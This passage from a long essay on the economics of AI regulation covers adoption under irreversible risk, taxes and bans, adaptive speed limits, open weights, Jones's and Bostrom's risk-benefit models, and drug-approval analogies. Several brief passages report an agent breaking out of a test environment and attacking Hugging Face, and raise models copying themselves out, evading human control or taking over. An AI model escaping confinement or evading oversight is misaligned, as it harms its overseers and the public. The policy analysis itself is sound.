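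If the believed probability of a disaster falls to 0.1, L rises to about 1.39. If damage is spread evenly across sectors from one to five times output, as in an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the share of sectors that should switch then rises from about 1% to about 10%. The new technology would also pull further ahead of the old one during the 16 years that this learning takes, which would raise L to about 2.4 and the share to roughly a third.

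### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

If the new technology grows by 3% a year instead of 4%, and the believed probability of a disaster is still 0.2, L is about 1.11, so more sectors should switch to the less promising technology. This is because the damage also grows more slowly, which makes its present value 50 times the first year's amount instead of 100 times. The same acceptable loss of 5.6 therefore allows an excess of 0.11 a year.

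Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the technology's benefits lie in the distant future. If growth is close to the discount rate, those benefits are enormous, and waiting a few years loses only a small share of them. The harm from an irreversible disaster would be correspondingly enormous, so almost no sector should switch to the technology yet.

This result compares technologies with the same lead over the old one, but a faster-growing technology builds up its lead sooner, which can favour earlier adoption for a while. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth calls for more adoption when the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the new technology's output.

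Their quantitative example assumes a discount rate of 4%, annual growth of 2% under the old technology, and a new technology that starts out equally good. They set the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the median that AI experts gave for existential risk in a survey, to include lesser disasters. On the best path, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it brings growth of 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it brings 3.8%. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

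The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that a disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output every year. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. They also assume that the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. Real developers fund new AI systems partly with revenue from old ones, so slow adoption would probably slow the technology too, and delay would cost more than it does in the model. The argument concerns the use of AI in particular sectors and does not directly support stopping research.

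### Which taxes and bans restore the best path

Firms ignore the part of the damage that falls on others, so without regulation they switch to the new technology too early. A Pigouvian tax on using the technology can fully correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected present value of the damage that the firm ignores.

Suppose a disaster in social media would cause damage equal to three times the sector's output, and the firms would bear a third of it. With the values in the table, the tax is 0.005 × (3 − 1) / 0.01, or 1. This equals the sector's entire output with the new technology, so the tax works as a ban. The tax would fall over time if no disaster occurred.

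A single tax rate for all sectors restores the best path only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Otherwise firms switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would be among the first to switch at any tax rate. In such cases a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can do better than a single tax rate. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms ignore part of the damage, some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation, but it need not restore the best path. Combining a ban with a tax is generally better than either alone.

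All of these policies require officials to know roughly how much damage AI could do in each sector. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar judgement when it classifies some uses of AI as high-risk.

### When people learn only by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about the danger arrives whether or not anybody uses the technology. In a paper on the best rate of AI adoption, Gans instead assumes that people can discover harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover it the more they use it.

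Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 30 in each. Using it for one period yields 10 − 10.5, or −0.5, on average, so a society that could not learn anything would not adopt it. But if everyone uses it in the first period, society finds out whether it is harmful. If people can then stop, adopting the technology is worthwhile despite the expected loss at the outset. They lose 0.5 on average in the first period and gain 6.5 on average in the second, since there is a 65% chance that they can safely continue.

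If they cannot stop, full adoption loses 0.5 on average in both periods. The best plan is then a partial rollout to a little under half of the users, which is worth about 1 in total. It gives society a fair chance of discovering any harm while keeping more than half of the possible users away from it.

Gans concludes that if people can reverse the adoption of a technology, the chance to learn by using it makes faster adoption optimal. If they cannot reverse it, the effect depends on what they would have done without learning. Those who would have adopted the technology at once should be more careful, while those who would have rejected it may have reason to try it on a small scale.

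Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, design a policy for this kind of learning. A regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or require a test with a limited group of users. After a test, it uses the results to approve a wider release or withdraw the system. The chance of learning something rises with the size of the group, but each extra user adds less than the one before. In one version of their formula, if a test with a million users were certain to give an answer, a test with 250,000 would have a 50% chance of doing so and a test with 10,000 would have a 10% chance.

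They prefer this policy to taxes because developers may be more optimistic about their products than the rest of society. A developer that believes its model is harmless expects to pay almost nothing in damages, so the prospect of damages does not deter it, however rich it is. The regulator could adjust a tax for the developer's optimism if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to misreport its beliefs. Testing first and then deciding avoids this problem. However, the proof uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate the results, so it is less reassuring if the developer is right.

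The policy also depends on being able to withdraw a system after release. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight, so a test has no value because nobody can act on its results. This leaves out the possibility of testing a system in a form the developer can withdraw before releasing it in one the developer cannot.

### Which dangers can wait for evidence

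Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" when the information can be had without taking the irreversible step, and "dependent" when it comes only from taking that step. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies off the Californian coast, but it can learn what drilling would do to wildlife by paying for biological research. Fisher and Hanemann think that learning about environmental dangers is usually independent, though they accept that each case has to be checked.

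Researchers can study some of AI's dangers before release and others only afterwards. They can measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, and check whether it breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agent did when it attacked Hugging Face. But laboratory tests cannot show what happens to a generation of pupils who grow up with AI tutors, or to politics when every campaign uses AI to write its messages. Gans notes that such tests are least reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For these slower social harms, a limited release with close observation is better than a long ban, which would teach little.

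Learning by use has a drawback when the harm is catastrophic, because the first clear evidence may come too late. In Gans's model, a small rollout does a small amount of harm, which serves as a warning. An AI system that can help somebody start an epidemic might give no such warning, since one user in a thousand could cause the whole disaster. Laboratory tests may miss some of the danger, but a regulator has more reason to rely on them here than to experiment on the public.

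### Adaptive speed limits

Most regulators will learn about a technology both as time passes and as more people use it, which suggests letting its use grow gradually. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) find that when larger investments teach the investor more, investing gradually is the best strategy under some conditions.

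In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a government should do when a private firm controls how fast a technology is scaled up. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered a firm that learns only by developing the technology. In the 2026 paper, the firm also learns by waiting. In each period it decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never reverse the increase. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm.

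The government does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants, so it looks for the rule that gives society the best average result under the least favourable combination of the firm's knowledge and motives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The government caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing while it stays under it.

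For instance, a regulator could let the number of people with access to a new model double every three months. It could stop the increase after a serious incident, or allow faster growth after good results from independent tests. The cap could also apply to the scale of development, such as the computation used in each new training run.

The government sets the cap at the pace at which it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. In the least favourable case, the firm knows nothing more than the government, and no rule can do better than that pace. If the firm knows more, it may go more slowly than the cap allows. The proof assumes that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. So news bad enough to slow the firm is also bad enough that society should want the firm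 to slow down.

Other rules can offer the same guarantee, for example by adding certain taxes or payments below the cap. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these rules that is also time-consistent. This means the government never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Firms have more reason to trust a rule that the government will not later want to abandon. Payments that push a firm towards the cap are not time-consistent, because the government would eventually prefer to let the firm stop early.

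### What the proof assumes about the regulator

The government in this model can put a probability on the technology being harmful, and the firm starts from the same probability. The government also knows how much good or harm each level of the technology would do in either case, and what kinds of evidence to expect. It can see how far the firm has scaled up and can enforce the cap. Real regulators would struggle with each of these, and frontier developers are more likely than officials to notice that an AI system has gained a new ability.

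The best worst-case guarantee therefore protects the public against mistakes about what the firm knows and wants, but not against mistakes about the danger itself. If officials believe the chance of harm is 1% when the evidence supports 10%, their cap will be too loose.

The model also assumes that the government wants only what is best for society. A real agency could use an adjustable cap to favour the largest developers, or a minister could use it to punish a critic. The model also includes only one firm, whereas a real speed limit would have to cover every firm near the frontier because they are racing each other.

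Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that governments need such limits yet. They consider the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, and the Hugging Face breach came the following month. The breach is the kind of evidence that should tighten an adaptive limit, though it does not prove them wrong. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model is allowed to help build its successors is also a form of speed limit. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than an adaptive limit, but it is too long if the tests take two weeks and too short if they take two years.

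### Open weights and online access

Publishing a model's weights is about as irreversible as any step in AI. Once other people have copied the files, the developer cannot recall them. A developer that instead offers a model online can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and switch it on again later.

Online access therefore greatly reduces the benefits lost by waiting. In the example at the start of this section, publishing now was worth 70, while keeping the model from everyone for a year and then publishing it if it proved safe was worth 90. Suppose the developer offers the model online during that year and society gets 8 of the 10 in first-year benefits. The total rises to 98, because only 2 is lost by delaying publication instead of 10. Online use may also provide some of the evidence about whether the model is safe.

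In Gans's model, a partial rollout is the best plan when people cannot reverse adoption, but this is hardly possible with open weights. If a developer releases the weights to 5% of internet users, any of those users can pass them on. The nearest equivalents are to publish a weaker model first and see what people do with it, or to lend the full weights to a few trusted laboratories and risk a leak.

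Offering a model online cannot be fully undone either. Switching it off does not erase the malicious code it has already written or the dangerous instructions it has already given. Competitors may also have trained their own models on its answers. For the worst dangers, a developer should therefore test a model thoroughly before any release and treat withdrawal only as a backup.

A year of safe use online also does not show how dangerous a model could become after its weights are published, because users of published weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further, which customers of an online service usually cannot do to the same extent. Before publication, the developer should therefore have experts alter a copy in these ways and see how dangerous it becomes. Publication does allow thousands of independent researchers to examine the weights, and they may find problems that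 the developer missed. This is a form of learning by doing, but nobody can take the model back if the problem they find is severe.

Waiting to release a model is also less valuable if anyone can already download an equally capable one, because another may add little risk.

For development, the irreversibility argument mainly supports strong security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can publish them, so the developer no longer chooses when to release them. Training by itself is usually reversible, because a developer can delete a model that it has kept secure. A ban on training needs another reason, such as evidence that the model might copy itself to outside computers before anyone could delete it.

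### Learning about a risk and reducing it

A delay can give people time to learn more about a danger or to reduce it. During an extra year, biologists may finish a trial that shows whether a model helps novices to make a pathogen, though the trial would not change the danger itself. During the same year, hospitals may repair flaws in their software, so that a model that is good at hacking can do less damage even if nobody learns anything about the model.

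Suppose, in the earlier example, that a year of repairs would cut the possible loss from 300 to 100. If the developer then published the weights without new evidence, the average result would be 90 − 10, or 80, which is better than the 70 from publishing at once. If evidence also arrived, the developer could avoid the remaining loss, and the average would be 90. The repairs therefore reduce the value of the evidence from 30 to 10.

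Gans finds a similar effect when people learn by using a technology they can later give up. Investing in harm reduction makes experiments less risky but also makes their results less valuable, because there is less harm to discover. Gans suggests measures such as better cybersecurity, spending on education and social security for people who lose their jobs, and a time-stamped archive of historical records that nobody can alter, so that people can detect AI forgeries.

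Koh and Sanguanmoo's main result is about learning alone, but they extend it to include risk reduction. In the extension, a harmful technology can become safe over time, for instance because researchers find a technical solution or lawmakers pass better rules. They assume that this is no easier once the technology has spread widely. Under that assumption, an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, though the government has to recalculate the cap.

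Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview probably served both to generate information about risks and to give defenders time for repairs. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the first purpose, but the time would have been useful even if Anthropic had learned nothing.

A government that delays a model should say whether it aims to learn more or to reduce the risk, because the two purposes call for different conditions. If the aim is to learn, the order should name the question, fund or require the tests, and end when the answer is clear enough to decide. If the aim is to reduce the risk, someone has to be responsible for the repairs, and the delay should last until they are done. For example, more tests would not help a hospital that already knows its software is unsafe but has no money to replace it.

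## The benefits lost through delay

A delay has a drawback even when people learn a great deal from it. If advanced AI would bring new medicines, higher incomes and better protection against other dangers, people alive today lose part of those benefits with each year of delay, and anyone who dies in the meantime loses all of them. This is the strongest argument against delay, because the lives that a delay might save have to be weighed against deaths that AI could have prevented.

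### How much danger growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of use carries a 1% risk, which Jones says is an invented figure, of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI and, if it survives, keeps the standard of living it has reached.

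One more year of use adds 10% to everybody's consumption, meaning what they spend on goods and services, and puts every life at a 1% risk. The extra year is worthwhile as long as:

v(c) < g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g / δ is 10, which is more than 6, so Americans should start using AI. As they get richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives, but they would still lose everything if they died. So v(c) rises, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

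How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, a 10% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If γ is 2, a 10% rise is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people consume about 55 times as much as now. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption rises by only 57%.

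| γ | Consumption when society should stop (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5. That is below 6, so society should never start, whichever of these values γ has.

A γ of 2 also limits how much money can improve anyone's well-being. In the model, well-being becomes 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A single gamble for unlimited wealth would therefore be worth a risk of at most one in seven.

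Poorer people have more to gain from growth. If the yearly risk is 2% and γ is 2, the average American should not use AI at all, but somebody with half the average consumption should use it for about five years and accept a total risk of 10%. A limit that suits Americans may therefore be too strict for people in poorer countries. However, the model assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it would if the economy were going to grow by 2% a year anyway.

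Longer life raises the acceptable risk more than extra money does. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones found that the acceptable risk rises from 4% to 25% or more if AI also halves the death rate. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra purchases. Someone who expects to live 40 more years, and cares only about how long they live, would accept a risk of up to 50% to live 80 more. If they valued each later year 2% less than the one before, they would still accept about 28%. Jones does not regard his results as predictions or advice.

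### Ten million dollars a life

A high value of life also makes safety worth a lot of money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this is more than 5% of output a year. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its output as people stayed at home to avoid Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

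The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk with certainty, but real spending would achieve less. Jones's main example assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

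Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures are too uncertain to set a budget, because nobody knows how well safety spending works, but they suggest that the right amount could be very large even if future generations are given no weight.

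This is a case for spending on safety, and justifying restrictions would take a further argument. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to invest in making it safer. A government could fund safety research without holding back any model, either through general taxation or through a tax on AI chips, which Jones raises as a possibility.

A delay is harder to justify when it can lead to deaths as well as lost income. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth $10,000 a person. If the delay also postponed treatments that would have saved one person in 1,000, that loss would be worth $10,000 a person too, and any lost income would make the total losses exceed the benefit. Placing a higher value on life would not change how the deaths compare with the reduced risk, since it would raise the value of both equally. A rule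 that costs developers money but causes little delay, such as a requirement to secure a model's weights, is much easier to justify.

### A 97% risk for a longer life

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, takes the argument about lives furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he now compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because patients who refuse the operation will die anyway.

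In his simplest model, society launches superintelligence at once or never does. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives an average of around 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching gives people a longer life on average if:

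(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The 1,400 years are the total that people would have left, including the 40, but the limit would be about 97% even if they were additional.

This rule compares only average lifespans. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although their average remaining lifespan would be the same if they refused. He allows for this with an adjustment from health economics that gives later years less weight. In the simplest model, this adjustment lowers the limit only to about 93%. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

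### When to launch

A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is p and falls at a rate r each year, and a share m₀ of people die each year before the launch. Waiting a little longer removes a risk of r × p. It also means that a share m₀ of people die before the launch and lose their 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as rp is greater than m₀(1 − p). Bostrom's full formula also counts the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait, which brings in m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch. It is best to wait as long as:

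p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, m₀ is 2.5%, and if they have 1,400, m₁ is 0.07%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the limit is about 19%. A developer should wait until the risk is no higher than that, then launch.

The table applies the formula to several cases. The first figure is the best wait in years, and the figure in brackets is the best wait if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before.

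| Risk today | Risk falls by 2% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 20% | 0 (0) | 0.7 (2.6) | 2.6 (2.6) |
| 50% | 0 (21.6) | 9.4 (11.3) | 3.9 (3.9) |

The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. Discounting later years usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next decade. But if life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner.

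The formula overstates the harm of short delays. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year. With a death rate of 0.8%, the limit in the 10% column falls from 19% to about 6%. A 10% risk would then justify at least a short wait, whereas under Bostrom's figures the best choice is to launch immediately.

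Young and old people also have conflicting interests in the launch date, which an average obscures. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 70 years left should prefer to wait more than five years. Sick and poor people also have reason to want an earlier date. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner. But if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, such a government should launch later, because an early launch then mostly endangers the young. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old age would be much more enjoyable in good health.

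### Hurry first, then pause

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then examine that system in a confined setting and use it to help with their work, instead of studying only weaker ones. He assumes a burst of very rapid progress for weeks or months, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little.

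On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up the first stage, so that the most productive period of safety research starts sooner.

The advice to pause late is more convincing than the advice to hurry. A month with the real system probably teaches researchers more than a month with a weaker one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a late pause. But nobody has yet observed the assumed burst of progress, and the pause may not happen. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. If everyone hurried and nobody paused, only the more dangerous half of the plan would be carried out. The system also has to stay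 confined while researchers study it, and OpenAI's test environment failed to confine an agent in July 2026.

Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. If it exempts national security, the work may move to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. These are mostly reasons to design a pause carefully. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

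### Killing some people to extend other lives

In Bostrom's models, the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. Under the simplest rule, a 97% chance that everybody dies is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of that. Even a 5% risk is equivalent to killing about 400 million people.

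A defender of the rule could reply that a risk everyone shares is fairer than a plan with certain victims. Governments do accept small shared risks, such as the deaths that a new motorway will cause. But the rule counts only years of life, so its defender would need a separate principle to appeal to fairness. Fairness may also count against the launch, since the old and the sick have much more to gain from it than the young. The comparison with surgery also has a weakness, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas a developer would decide for everyone. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

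The deaths from delay still matter, but the objection shows that a longer average life is not enough to justify a launch. Anyone who relies on the average must also explain why imposing the risk is acceptable.

### People who are not yet born

Haggstrom also objects that the models leave out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom excluded them on purpose and left the wider question for later. But many people alive today care about what happens to humanity after they die, so even a model of their own interests should give some weight to the future. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, and argues that it roughly cancels out because old and young people care about each other.

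Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits that future people receive. Suppose future people count for as much as 14,000 years of life for each person alive today, and that they would exist with or without superintelligence. The simplest rule becomes:

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 14,000) > 40 + 14,000

The limit falls from 97% to about 9%. If future people count for ten times as much, it falls to about 1%. Superintelligence might also improve future lives, which would raise these limits, but future people could still get most of that improvement from a later launch.

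Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, people alive today do best if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%, which leaves them about 910 years of life on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. In Jones's work, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

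Some utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, give future people so much weight that the deaths caused by a delay hardly matter. They reason that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. This is plausible for an asteroid that kills all complex life. But if AI replaced humanity, it might build its own civilisation, whose members might be conscious and live good lives. The future could then still contain a great deal of value, so a utilitarian who does not favour one species over another could not treat human extinction as the loss of nearly all future value.

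On this view, an AI takeover would most clearly harm the people alive when it happens. These people would also miss new treatments if governments delayed AI. So the deaths from delay count in full, and going ahead would be favoured if the risk of catastrophe were low enough.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses 62 million deaths a year as negligible. However, it assumes that the AI systems would be conscious and live well, and nobody knows whether they would. Since humanity could not undo its own replacement, that uncertainty is a reason to wait and learn more. The argument also applies only to disasters that leave an AI civilisation behind, which an engineered pandemic would not. People who are not utilitarians may simply want humanity to survive.

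### What a restriction would really withhold

The largest numbers in this debate depend on the assumption that superintelligence would let people live very long lives. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit on acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest rule would be 33% instead of 97%. If it added four years, which would still be a huge achievement for medicine, the limit would be 9%, and if it added one, about 2%.

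New treatments also take time to reach patients. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because most new medicines have to pass long clinical trials. If trials and manufacturing hold up a drug, a six-month pause in training models may delay it by much less than six months.

A limit on training frontier models also need not cover specialised medical AI, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from specialised AI would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. If it raised average remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best wait in his formula, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, would rise from about eight months to almost 16 years. Frontier models may still find treatments that specialised systems cannot, and some specialised biology systems may also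 be dangerous. The benefit lost to a restriction is the difference between the treatments people would get with it and without it, which may be far smaller than everything AI could do for medicine.

The loss also depends on the length of the delay. About 10 million people, or one person in 800, die in any 60 days. If a new system would have prevented every one of those deaths, a 60-day test would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 800 to save more lives than it lost. A much smaller cut would be enough for a model that only makes medical researchers somewhat faster. An indefinite ban is harder to defend, because the deaths continue every year while the gains in safety may slow down.

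The models differ mainly in these assumptions:

| Model | Size of the benefit | Risk reduced per year of delay | Whose welfare counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Growth of 10% a year; in an extended version, a lower death rate too | None; each year of use adds 1% or 2% in the simple version | A population of constant size |
| Jones on spending | Survival, at $10 million a life | None from delay; ten years of spending cut the risk from 1% to 0.67% | People now alive; one variant adds a future generation |
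| Bostrom, now or never | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | None | People now alive |
| Bostrom, choice of date | 1,400 years, with better quality of life in some versions | A fixed share of the remaining risk | People now alive |
| Bostrom, two stages | 1,400 years of better life | Moderate at first, very fast once the capability exists, then slower | People now alive |

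## General-purpose models: approval without a defined use

Many people want AI models to pass a test before release like the one for new medicines. The maker of a medicine first has to prove that it works, which is why new medicines reach patients slowly. Governments insist on this because patients, and often doctors, cannot judge a drug for themselves. A similar test would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because officials judge a medicine for a stated use and the model does not have one.

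### Why some products need approval

Anyone can judge a chair by sitting in it, but a patient who takes a pill and recovers doesn't know whether the pill helped, because most people get over most illnesses anyway. Any liver damage from the pill may also take years to appear.

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the main example, how this kind of ignorance can drive good products off the market. Suppose that half the drugs on sale are worth $100 to a patient and the other half are worth $20. Patients who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $60. If a good drug costs $70 to make, its maker will stop selling it, and only the $20 drugs will remain.

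Labels, independent ratings and guarantees can often solve this problem more cheaply than an approval system. Approval is easier to justify when the evidence is too technical for buyers, a bad product can kill them, and nobody would produce the evidence otherwise. Clinical trials are expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for one if its rivals can make the same claims without running their own.

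This argument works well for AI that a company sells for one purpose. A hospital cannot check scan-reading software by glancing at a few results, so it is in much the same position as a patient. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models.

### Drug approval and its two errors

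A drug maker starts by naming a use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. It then runs trials that randomly assign people to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a large difference in their health is probably due to the drug. Officials decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for that use. They may accept hair loss from a cancer drug but would not accept it from a headache pill.

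Officials can err by approving a harmful drug, or by delaying or rejecting a useful one. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed drugs are useful and 20 are harmful. A lenient standard lets through 72 useful drugs and 5 harmful ones, while a strict standard lets through 60 useful drugs and 1 harmful one. The strict standard blocks 4 more harmful drugs but also 12 more useful ones, so it is better only if a harmful drug does more than three times as much damage as a useful one does good. Larger trials can reduce both errors, but they take longer.

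Before 1962, drug makers in the United States had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless officials objected. Thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug makers to prove that a new drug was effective and to get explicit approval before selling it.

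Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the effects of the 1962 US drug amendments. The number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been the ineffective ones, and concluded that the loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

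Later research made the amendments look less harmful. The number of new drugs began to fall before 1962, and it fell abroad too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s but also about threefold in Britain, which had milder rules. This suggests that the amendments caused only part of the fall. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough.

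Another weakness of Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is that it relied partly on what people bought, which is poor evidence of a drug's value if buyers cannot judge it. After experts reviewed drugs approved before the amendments, officials classed about 1,050 of some 3,400 products as ineffective. Strict approval probably slowed innovation, but it also protected patients from more useless drugs than Peltzman thought.

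### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The developer of a general-purpose model could name a use, but "answering questions" is too broad to test in any trial. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes testing everything such a model might be good at as nearly impossible. Safety engineers have the same difficulty. They normally judge a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on frontier models mostly considers dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model evading human control (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*).

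Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for a use that officials never assessed, so drug regulation also tolerates some uncertainty about use. But a doctor who does this has medical training and is responsible for the patient, while most people use chatbots without supervision from anyone with comparable training.

Officials also have no obvious baseline for comparison. If a model gives legal advice, they could compare it with a lawyer, a search engine, last year's model or no advice at all. The model may be better than nothing for a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, but worse than the lawyer a company could hire instead.

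A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a model's abilities can change without the developer doing anything. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users can get better answers by asking the model to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine, or training it further on specialised data. They also describe a user who discovered, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that a particular nonsense word made it malfunction. Officials could require fresh approval after every change, but then developers might put off useful repairs. If officials required it only after expensive changes, they would miss a free tool that made the model much more dangerous.

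The most important difference is who gets hurt. In a drug trial, the same patients receive the benefits and suffer the side effects, so doctors can measure both. When a fraudster uses a model, the fraudster benefits and the victim bears the loss, and a trial with honest volunteers would show neither. The fraudster also doesn't need protection from a bad purchase, since the model does what the fraudster wants. Requiring approval to prevent misuse therefore has to be justified by harm to outsiders rather than by buyers' ignorance.

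Officials could still approve a medical or legal product for its stated use, and separately test the underlying model for a short list of dangerous abilities. *Certified Safe* calls on governments to seriously consider approval for frontier models, but lists steps they should take first. A check for dangerous abilities is narrower than drug approval because it doesn't show that the model is useful. Without a measured benefit to weigh against the danger, officials would need to set a limit in advance.

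### California's veto

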